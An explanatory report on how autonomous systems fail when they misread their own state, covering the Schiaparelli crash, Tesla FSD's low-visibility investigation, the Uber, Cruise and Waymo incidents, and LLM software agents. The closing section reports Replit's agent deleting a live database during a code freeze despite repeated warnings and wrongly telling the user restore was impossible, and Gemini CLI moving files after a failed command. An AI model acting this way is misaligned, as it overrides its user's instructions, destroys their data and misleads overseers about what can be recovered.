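Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), its parachute opened normally at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres per hour. The lander then rotated faster than its designers had expected, and its rotation sensor saturated, staying at the top of its measuring range for about a second.

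Like Ingenuity, Schiaparelli added up its measured rotations to track its orientation, so even a brief error stayed in the total. For example, if a sensor with a maximum reading of 150 degrees per second stayed at that maximum for one second while the lander swung out and back, the software would add a 150-degree turn that had not happened.

A saturated reading still means "at least this fast". An estimator that interprets it this way will greatly increase the uncertainty of its orientation estimate, so later readings can correct it. Schiaparelli's software came out of the saturation with a large error in its orientation estimate and kept using that estimate. The root causes in ESA's *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Anomaly Inquiry* include the modelling of the parachute's opening and the persistence time of the flag that marks the sensor as saturated.

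The error became harmful when the lander began using its radar altimeter. The radar measures distance along slanted beams, and the software multiplies each distance by the cosine of the beam's angle from straight down to get a height. The cosine of any angle between 90 and 180 degrees is negative, so if the software wrongly puts a beam at 120 degrees, it converts a distance of 4,000 metres to a height of −2,000 metres. Schiaparelli's computer made this kind of error and calculated that the lander was below the ground.

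The software checked the radar's altitude against the navigation system's, and the check failed. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* explains that the software used the radar result anyway because the designers considered a landing impossible without radar. The software had no test for whether an altitude was physically plausible.

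The designers were right about the radar, which worked correctly throughout. But a disagreement between two sources doesn't show which one is faulty, and the software never checked its orientation estimate. The negative altitude should have shown that this estimate was wrong. A lander hanging from a parachute can't be underground, so either the radar or the orientation estimate had to be wrong, and the sensor used to estimate orientation had just saturated.

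The Schiaparelli lander released its parachute early and fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30. It then switched on the equipment meant for the surface while it was still about 3.7 kilometres up. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* estimates that the lander hit the ground at 540 kilometres per hour.

Changing the threshold would not have been a good fix for either lander. A wider limit would have let ispace's software accept the altimeter's reading over the crater, but would also have exposed it to the altimeter faults the filter was meant to catch. A stricter test on Schiaparelli's rotation readings could have discarded valid data about a real swing. In both cases, the engineers had not simulated the event, so the software misinterpreted the readings.

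ESA could reconstruct the sequence because Schiaparelli transmitted data throughout its descent, which Ran could not do under the ice. Jan Wörner, then ESA's director general, said a successful landing would probably have left the other weak spots undiscovered.

### Falsified satellite positions

An attacker can also cause false readings deliberately by broadcasting imitation satellite signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position, a technique known as spoofing. In September 2023 OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and aircraft operators, published crew reports from the Middle East. One came from a business jet flying from Europe to Dubai, which lost satellite navigation over Iraq. Its inertial navigation, which normally serves as a backup, failed too. The crew realized something was wrong only when the autopilot began turning left and right. The displayed position was about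 80 nautical miles off the aircraft's track, and the aircraft nearly entered Iranian airspace without clearance.

A gate easily catches a large, sudden jump, but it offers little protection against an attacker who shifts the position gradually. Suppose a parked robot's estimator moves its position halfway towards each satellite reading, and its gate accepts readings within 4.2 metres of the predicted position. If the attacker moves the false position half a metre further away with each reading, the readings stay only about 1 metre ahead of the prediction on average. The gate accepts almost all of them, and after 200 readings the estimate is about 100 metres out. To catch this, the robot needs a source that the attacker doesn't control, such as wheel sensors that register no movement.

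### When the sensor itself gets worse

A gate tests one reading at a time. Degradation detection checks whether a system's sensors still work well enough for the task, and it must catch failures that produce no strange numbers. For example, when a camera faces a low sun, the software may miss a car in the picture. If the software expected an empty road, that result will pass any comparison with the prediction.

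When a camera's software reports no vehicle ahead, the chance that it is wrong depends on the viewing conditions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a vehicle is ahead. The software detects a vehicle that is there 99% of the time in clear air but only 30% of the time in glare, and in both conditions it reports a vehicle on an empty road 1% of the time. If it reports no vehicle, the chance that one is there is 0.25% in clear air and 15% in glare. A planner that ignores the glare therefore underestimates this chance by a factor of about 60.

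The software could look for glare or fog directly, for example by measuring contrast or checking how far ahead it can detect lane markings. It then needs a threshold for when the view is too poor, and setting that threshold again means trading off missed faults against false alarms.

### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The most extensive public record of this problem concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes using only cameras, and the driver must supervise it and take over when needed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating it in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

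On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Its opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes that killed one person and injured another. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, which is the number of cars with FSD and doesn't mean that investigators found a fault in each. The agency was also examining six more recent incidents that might be related.

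The two documents describe FSD's suspected defect differently. The 2024 document describes a failure to react properly to reduced visibility, such as fog, while the 2026 document describes a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions impairing its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings where FSD also failed to detect the conditions or gave the driver too little warning. In each of these additional crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The document reports this last finding for the additional crashes, though some press accounts apply it to all nine.

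A late alert can be almost as useless as none. At 30 metres per second, a driver who needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking will travel 90 metres in that time. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 64 metres. An alert one second before impact leaves only 30 metres.

Tesla introduced its degradation detection when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed the required crash report on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had received it.

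The update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, which is a weak result for a remedy, though the sample is small. Even in those three, an earlier alert would have helped only if the driver reacted. The other six are harder to interpret because the public documents don't explain why the update would have made no difference.

### How loudly to warn the driver

A system can detect that its sensors are degraded and still fail to get the driver's attention. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), NHTSA asks what led to the change and whether Tesla tested its effect on drivers. The circumstances of the nine crashes suggested to investigators that the drivers may not have known that FSD could no longer see properly, or that they had to act themselves.

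The letter doesn't give Tesla's reasons, but a designer might make an alert less sensitive to reduce false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and a detector sounds in 95% of those minutes but also in 1% of the others. Only about one alert in twelve is then genuine, and drivers will soon learn to ignore it. With a stricter threshold, the detector might sound in only 0.1% of the good minutes but catch only 70% of the dangerous ones. About two alerts in five would then be genuine, but the detector would miss six times as many dangerous minutes as before.

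Several of the requests concern this trade-off. NHTSA asks for the detector's thresholds and its counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also asks whether Tesla's changes to reduce unneeded braking in poor visibility caused the system to miss more real cases. Another request covers the timing from when an obscured stretch of road comes into view, through recognition and the alert, to when FSD hands over control. Tesla must also describe any reduced-visibility conditions that the system can't recognize.

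The driver is FSD's fallback, and a driver who overestimates the system has less reason to watch the road closely in fog. The letter quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has.

The answers were not public in early December 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline from 12 August to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on the list of alerts and on false alarms. The August deadline still applied to the question about the red alert and the chime. By 5 December NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the agency typically finishes an engineering analysis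 within 18 months and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall. In this case, that would mean finishing by September 2027.

The public may never see some of Tesla's answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that an earlier Tesla response in the same case is confidential in full, so no redacted version exists.

### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

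The investigation has revived an old argument about whether a car should rely on cameras alone. Musk argues that it should, because a second sensor can do more harm than good. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which he said Tesla had turned off its radar because vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. Musk also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough.

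Radar can also pick up stray reflections and misinterpret objects, as Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us* points out, and software has to combine its readings carefully with those of the other sensors. This went badly wrong on Schiaparelli, where the radar was working but the software combined its readings with a wrong orientation. Extra sensors also add to the price of every car. TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* notes that Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, and other developers also pay for more expensive laser sensors.

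A second kind of sensor is useful because it fails under different conditions. Glare, fog and dust affect radar far less than they affect a camera. The table illustrates the benefit with invented error rates. The camera misses 1% of vehicles in clear air and 40% in fog, while the radar misses 10% in both. On an empty road, the camera reports a vehicle 1% of the time and the radar 3%. The example assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent.

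| Rule for reporting a vehicle | Missed in clear air | Missed in fog | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1% | 40% | 1% |
| Radar alone | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Either sensor reports one | 0.1% | 4% | 4% |
| Both sensors report one | 11% | 46% | 0.03% |

In clear air, where most driving takes place, responding to either the camera or the radar raises the share of vehicles detected by less than one percentage point and produces four times as many false reports. In fog, the same approach cuts the share of vehicles missed from 40% to 4%. A better program would rely on the camera in clear air and give the radar more weight in fog. It would need to detect the fog, and radar can help with that too, because a strong radar echo where the camera finds nothing is a reason to suspect the camera.

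A program with accurate error rates for each sensor can ignore an extra reading that doesn't help. Musk's claim therefore has to be about how well real software combines the two sensors when engineers know the error rates only roughly. That worry is reasonable, but its strength depends on the radar and software available, so a conclusion reached with the coarse radars of 2021 may not hold for later ones.

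Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes a private message in which Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but said no such radar existed. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, who is openly critical of Tesla, pointed him to existing models, and Musk did not respond to that point.

People also crash in fog, but they are partly protected because they usually notice when they can't see and slow down. A camera system has to match that ability as well as human eyesight, which weakens the comparison with human drivers. NHTSA is questioning whether the system has that ability.

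In its letter of 2 July, NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", again by 23 September. Tesla had handed over the document itself earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers it relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. Its contents are not public. Electrek thinks it almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar catches things that cameras miss. Playtech is more careful and says the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case. The title is poor evidence for any of these readings, so the document shouldn't count for either side until someone outside Tesla and NHTSA can read it.

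### What nine crashes can settle

The nine crashes were examined closely, so they are good evidence that FSD's degradation detection can fail in ordinary conditions such as glare and fog. They don't show how often it fails, because crash reports leave out cases where FSD detected glare in time and the driver took over.

The number of failures is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, notes numerous reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crash. Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 2023 seven months later. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions in the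 federal records limit what outsiders can learn. Its three crashes should be added to the nine only if there is evidence that poor visibility played a part.

Calculating a crash rate also requires the distance driven. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) summarizes Tesla's published figures for FSD as a whole. Cars with FSD engaged travelled between 5.1 and 5.7 million miles per major collision (one in which an airbag deployed), while Teslas driven manually with active safety features travelled about 2.1 million. This comparison is fairer than Tesla's usual one with the US average of about 699,000 miles. By these figures, FSD with a supervising driver had fewer major collisions per mile overall, although the roads and conditions may differ between the two groups of Teslas.

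An overall collision rate can hide a serious problem in fog. Suppose FSD drives 540 million miles with 100 major collisions, or one per 5.4 million miles. If 1% of those miles are in poor visibility and 10 of the collisions happen there, the rate in poor visibility is one per 540,000 miles, ten times the overall rate. Excluding those miles and collisions would improve the overall rate only to one per 5.9 million miles. Manual driving is also more dangerous in fog, so a fair comparison would need the FSD and manual rates under the same conditions. Drivers who switch FSD off when the fog gets thick would distort even that comparison.

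The crashes provide even less evidence about radar, because all the cars in the investigation ran FSD on cameras alone and there is no matching group with radar for comparison. Radar might have detected some of the vehicles that FSD missed, or the software might have dismissed the echoes as false. Tests of the same software with and without radar, in the same fog, would be much better evidence. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any validation work in reduced visibility from before or after the 2021 switch to cameras, and for any comparisons between configurations.

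The agency has also asked Tesla for the miles driven each month since July 2024, broken down by vehicle model and by whether FSD, another assistance mode or the driver was in control. It did not ask for a breakdown by visibility, so even with a complete answer it could not calculate crash rates in glare, fog or dust.

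## Hazards missing from the system's model of the world

A car may receive good data about a hazard but have software with no way to represent what the data show. The planner may then treat a dangerous situation as safe, even though every sensor works as designed. An extra sensor can help a car whose cameras fail in fog, but it helps much less with this problem.

### Unsensed and unrepresented hazards

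A hazard is unsensed when no sensor provides usable data about it, as with the glass door that a laser passes through. It is unrepresented when sensors provide usable data but the planner's state has no variable, category or memory for the part that matters. A robot lacks a variable if its model records that a floor is wet but not how deep the water is. The robot that dirtied a rug lacked a category. A robot lacks memory if it detects a child running behind a parked van and, once the child is out of view, plans as if nobody were there.

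To tell poor sensing from a hazard missing from the system's model, an investigator can imagine replacing each sensor with a perfect one of the same kind, in the same place, and leaving the software unchanged. If the system would then have acted differently, poor sensing was at least part of the cause. If it would have acted the same way, the hazard may have been missing from the model, or the sensor may have been the wrong kind, since even a perfect laser scanner misses clean glass. The investigator therefore also has to check whether the original sensor data distinguished the dangerous situation from a safe one.

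When a model omits a hazard, the planner also assigns no value to measuring it. If shallow and deep water are the same state in the model, a depth reading can't change what the planner does, so the planner calculates zero gain from the reading and won't give up any reward to get it. Checking readings against predictions may not reveal the hazard either, because a flooded road matches what a model with a single "wet road" state predicts.

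### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at about 20 metres per second.

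The software first assigned each object to a class, such as vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle. It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. The software discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It gave unknown objects no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
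|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
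| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane, so the software registers an emergency |

A program can't calculate speed from a single position. If a woman 6 metres to the side of a car's path walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second, she will reach it in four seconds, but a program that has just discarded her earlier positions predicts that she will stay 6 metres away. A program that keeps two position readings taken a second apart, each with an error of about 10 centimetres, can calculate her speed to within about 14 centimetres per second without classifying her as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

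The prediction for unknown objects was also far too confident. The software had the least basis for predicting where these objects would go, yet it predicted only that they would stay still.

By the time the software registered an emergency, it was too late to stop within the limits Uber had set. The car could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and had to build up to that gradually. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds without braking. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision after that second, it would only sound an alert and start to slow gradually. The car hit the woman at about 63 kilometres per hour.

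Better sensors of the same kind would probably not have changed this. The car reported no sensor fault, and its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, had located her repeatedly. A sharper image might have helped the software keep one classification, and the NTSB notes that the software could sometimes predict a mid-road crossing if it classified someone as a pedestrian throughout. But it could not assign her the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and the positions it discarded already showed which way she was moving.

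Simulations after the crash support this reading. Uber replayed the scene with software from September 2018, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The newer software both classified objects better and kept their history, so the simulation can't show how much each change contributed. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. That system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

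The hazard was missing from the software's model, but Uber's staff knew about it. The company trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber's fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She was distracted by a television show she was streaming on her phone, and the agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

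Uber resumed public testing that December, at up to 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Its software now kept an object's history after reclassifying it, and could predict a pedestrian crossing at any point on the road. Uber also removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's braking system on and put a second person back in the car.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

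The engineering firm Exponent did a technical review, which a law firm used in the report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines both firms' findings into one timeline.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The software's predicted paths for the pedestrian and the other car are consistent with a collision |
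| −2.9 s | The other car hits her |
| −2.0 s | The Cruise software drops its track of her, then picks her up only intermittently |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 s | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The car hits her at about 30 km/h, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
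| 5.8 s | Wheel slip puts the software into a degraded mode |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The software had predicted paths for both the pedestrian and the other car but did not account for a possible collision between them. After the collision, it no longer recognized the person it had been tracking and registered only an occupied space in front of the car. Braking when she entered the lane would have avoided the impact.

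According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), whether the software kept the car in place or pulled it over after a collision depended on who else was involved, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. When a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian, the software wrongly registered a side impact and commanded the car to pull over. It also failed to identify that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so there was little reason to move, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

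The perfect-sensor test has a mixed result here. The car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar, and a perfect lidar in the same place would have had the same blind area. But a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors.

A stored record of the person could have made up for what the sensors missed. Suppose a car has just hit a person who is equally likely to be under it or lying clear of it. Its sensors would detect someone lying clear 95% of the time, but someone underneath only 10% of the time. The probability that the person is underneath and undetected is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that the person is clear and undetected is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If the sensors detect nobody, the probability that the person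 is underneath therefore rises to 0.45 / 0.475, or about 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show that detecting nobody after such an impact is a reason to stay still. A program that has dropped its track of the person can't make this calculation and will treat the same empty view as a clear road.

The car also started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over.

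Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled 950 units of its driving software a week later. It calculated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would occur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a million miles of test driving would have had about a 1% to 10% chance of including one. Cruise said the car would have stayed where it was with the updated software. The recall report describes a change to how the software detects and responds to a collision, but mentions no change to how it predicts collisions between other road users.

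### San Antonio, 2026

The cause of Waymo's more recent flood recall is less clear. The company's cars had trouble with high water in several cities in the spring of 2026. The timeline draws on the regulator's files and WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026), which summarizes reports by the San Antonio Express-News.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 April | An empty Waymo car has to be pulled from high water in San Antonio |
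| 20 April | Another empty car there drives into a flooded road, and Salado Creek sweeps it away |
| 20 April | Waymo restricts where and when its cars may drive |
| 24 April | Crews recover the car, and Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 11 May | The regulator acknowledges the recall of 3,791 vehicles |
| 20 May | A Waymo car gets stuck in a flood in Atlanta despite the restrictions |

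Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on 20 April the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), describes the problem as software that may let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads.

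The filings therefore show that the software had a category for floods, since it detected this one and registered that it might be impassable. They don't include the water's depth or speed, whether the software estimated either, or which sensors detected the flood. Waymo left the field for the cause blank. Either the model lacked something it needed to separate passable from impassable water, or the model was adequate and the planner chose the wrong response.

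A planner without a depth variable could behave this way even if it calculated average losses correctly. Suppose driving slowly through shallow water loses 1 point of reward, stopping to find another route loses 10, and entering impassable water loses 1,000. If one flagged stretch in 200 is impassable, driving on loses about 6 points on average, so the planner drives into every flagged stretch. If it could tell impassable water from shallow, it would stop only for the impassable stretches and lose about 1 point on average. If one stretch in 100 were impassable, the planner without depth would make the opposite mistake and stop at every flagged stretch, including the shallow ones.

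Water about 40 centimetres deep can float a 2,200-kilogram car with a floor of 9 square metres and 15 centimetres of ground clearance. A car floats once it displaces its own weight in water, which this one does when the water is about 25 centimetres above its underside. A current can push it off the road in shallower water.

Muddy water would hide the road from even a perfect camera or lidar, but a car could estimate the water's depth from the position of its edge and a map of road heights. If the edge of still water is where the road is at 100 metres, and the road dips to 99.2 metres, the water is about 80 centimetres deep at the lowest point. In 2018, Uber's test cars already had maps that recorded the slope of the road. In its filing, Waymo mentions that its cars use maps, but not whether these include heights. The estimate would be less reliable in fast-flowing water, whose surface can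 slope, or where the flood had washed away part of the road.

The car could also have stopped at the edge and waited for a person to look at the camera images. Stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision, which may be why the software behaved differently there, though Waymo has not said so.

Waymo's interim remedy changed the maps and kept cars away from fast roads when the weather made flooding likely. This relies on the people and programs that manage the fleet to supply the information the car lacks, so it works only if they get it in time. It failed in Atlanta, where, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, water trapped a car before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's own triggers had taken effect.

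A passenger's account of the same storm suggests a different failure. In AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), Rachael Knudsen, an employee of the newspaper, describes a ride in which her robotaxi got stuck in water three times. The second time, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. If her account is accurate, the software either did not detect the water or did not treat it as a hazard, whereas the San Antonio car did both. The third time, under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water although other cars were getting through more easily in the next lane. Those cars' movement was evidence of the water's depth, even without a view of the road surface. This is one person's account, and Waymo has published no data showing what the software registered.

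Waymo did not tell the AJC how its cars would respond to a flood that weather alerts can't predict, such as one from a burst water main. The final remedy was still in development in May, and in November robotaxis again got stuck on flooded streets, this time in San Francisco (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### Are these ordinary software defects?

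One could reasonably object that these failures have little to do with the limits of sensors. Uber and Cruise both changed their software. Uber reported that its new version would have prevented the death in Tempe without new sensors, and Cruise reported the same about the dragging in San Francisco. Discarding an object's history looks like a poor design decision of the kind engineers routinely find and correct. Cruise and Waymo also reported their problems to the regulator as defects.

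For Tempe, the objection is right that the sensors supplied what the planner needed. But the planner still assumed full observability, because it treated the classifier's latest output as the true state. The classification kept changing, which was a sign that it was unreliable. A planner with a belief about the object's type might have given it a 40% chance of being a vehicle, 35% of being a bicycle and 25% of being something else, and kept the same measured movement for all three. The chance of a collision would then not have depended on which label was most likely at that moment.

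Sensor limits did matter in the other two cases. The Cruise car's sensors could not detect most of the person beneath it, and water hid the road in San Antonio. Better code could have accounted for both limits, but only if it treated whatever was hidden from the sensors as unknown.

The word "defect" can also mislead people about how to find such problems. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car, and Koopman uses the term "functional insufficiencies", which covers a system that works as designed in a situation the design doesn't handle. Tests that compare a program with its specification won't reveal a gap that both share.

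The cause also determines the repair, but public filings don't always distinguish between possible causes. In July 2026, Waymo filed another recall because its cars could drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Better recognition would not help a car that recognized the zone but drove in because it gave priority to avoiding another hazard.

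The objection is stronger on practical grounds. Adding "person under the car" or "deep water" to the list of states is ordinary engineering work, but nobody can be sure the list is complete. A general check can limit the damage from whatever is still missing. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian for 6 metres instead of a possible 30 because its software stopped the car when it detected a slipping wheel, without identifying the person underneath.

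### Single cases and overall rates

Like the Tesla crashes, these cases don't show how often such failures happen. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), Waymo's own data from over 170 million driverless miles show its cars to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. That figure doesn't cover floods. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so it completed over three million between the first San Antonio incident and the Atlanta storm. Even ten flood incidents in that time would be about three per million trips.

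The rate per flooded road could still be high. If Waymo's cars met 1,000 impassable stretches in those weeks, ten incidents would mean they drove into 1% of them, but if they met only 20, they drove into half. Waymo has not published how many they met. The cars in both San Antonio incidents were empty, so the lack of injuries there is not evidence that a passenger would be safe in a car that floats away.

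Uber's record before Tempe gave no sign of a problem with pedestrians. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car hit something in only two, a bent post in one and a parked car in the other.

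## Software agents that do not check the state they act on

The agents in this section are language models connected to tools such as a command line or a database. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it, and the output goes back to the model as text. A driverless car's cameras run continuously, but a software agent usually gets no information about the computer it works on until it runs a command that returns some.

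### Commands as sensors

A software agent measures the state it acts on by listing files, querying databases and running tests. Each check shows part of that state and takes time, money or tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for. Listing a folder takes a fraction of a second, while running a large test suite can take many minutes.

Between measurements, the agent relies on its context, the running text of the task, which includes the commands it has already issued. The context may show a command to create a folder, but the folder exists only if the command worked and nobody has removed it since. The agent is therefore predicting the present state, much as a robot estimates its position by counting wheel turns.

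*Aegis* (2025), a study of how agents fail, found that 27% to 30% of failures with three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3) came from not gathering critical information or losing track of the state. In file tasks, agents often ran commands in the wrong folder because they were mistaken about which folder they were in.

A tool's reply can also be misleading. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) examines actions that take effect even though the agent receives an error or a timeout. Suppose 60% of payments that time out have already gone through. An agent that retries after every timeout will then make those payments twice. The study's remedy is a small program that checks whether the intended result already holds before it allows a retry. This made agents more reliable without any change to the model.

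### The Gemini CLI file loss

Gemini CLI is Google's command-line agent. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the loss to 21 July 2025. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells the analysis by the user, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta:

1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder.
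2. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder from inside it, and proposed to create a new folder and move the files there.
3. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked.
4. The agent moved the files. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file to the missing folder's name instead.
5. Each file took the same name and overwrote the one before it, so only the last survived.

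With ten files, the damage depends on how soon the agent looks.

| Moves made before the agent lists the folder | Files that survive | Files lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10, one with the wrong name | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 |

One listing before the first move would have shown that the folder was missing and saved all nine files. After the first move, the agent could still have renamed the file back. If creating a folder fails once in 100 attempts and each file holds an hour's work, skipping the check loses over five minutes of work on average, while the check takes about a second.

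The overwriting in step 5 is less certain than the missing check. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, readers quoted Gupta's warning that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command and had written the analysis with AI help. One reader objected that moving several files to a single missing name produces an error. An older Microsoft manual describes similar behaviour in PowerShell, a Windows command line, which gives the first file the missing folder's name and then reports an error because that name is taken. Nine of the ten files would then have stayed where they were, which does not explain the loss.

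The discussion also quotes a message in which the agent reported that it could not search outside the project folder. The new folder was supposed to be outside it. If the restriction also applied to listing directories, the agent could not check the destination itself and should have asked Gupta to look before moving anything.

The command itself could have included the check. Another reader showed that if the destination ends in a backslash, Windows treats it as a folder and, if that folder doesn't exist, reports that the path doesn't exist and moves nothing.

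### The Replit database deletion

The same month, an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business community run by Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", when the agent was not supposed to change anything. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

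The agent acted on unchecked assumptions and also disobeyed instructions, two failures that many accounts treat as one. The table separates them, using SaaStr's published account.

| What happened | Type of failure | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran destructive commands after queries came back empty | Unchecked state | The reason the queries were empty |
| Development work used the live database | Unchecked state | Which database the commands would change |
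| The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data | Unchecked state | Whether the restore function worked |
| The agent changed things during the freeze, despite eleven warnings in capitals | Disobeyed instruction | Nothing, since the instruction was in front of it |

An empty query result is weak evidence that a database contains nothing, because the query may name the wrong table or its filter may exclude every record. Counting the records without a filter would help to tell these cases apart without modifying any data.

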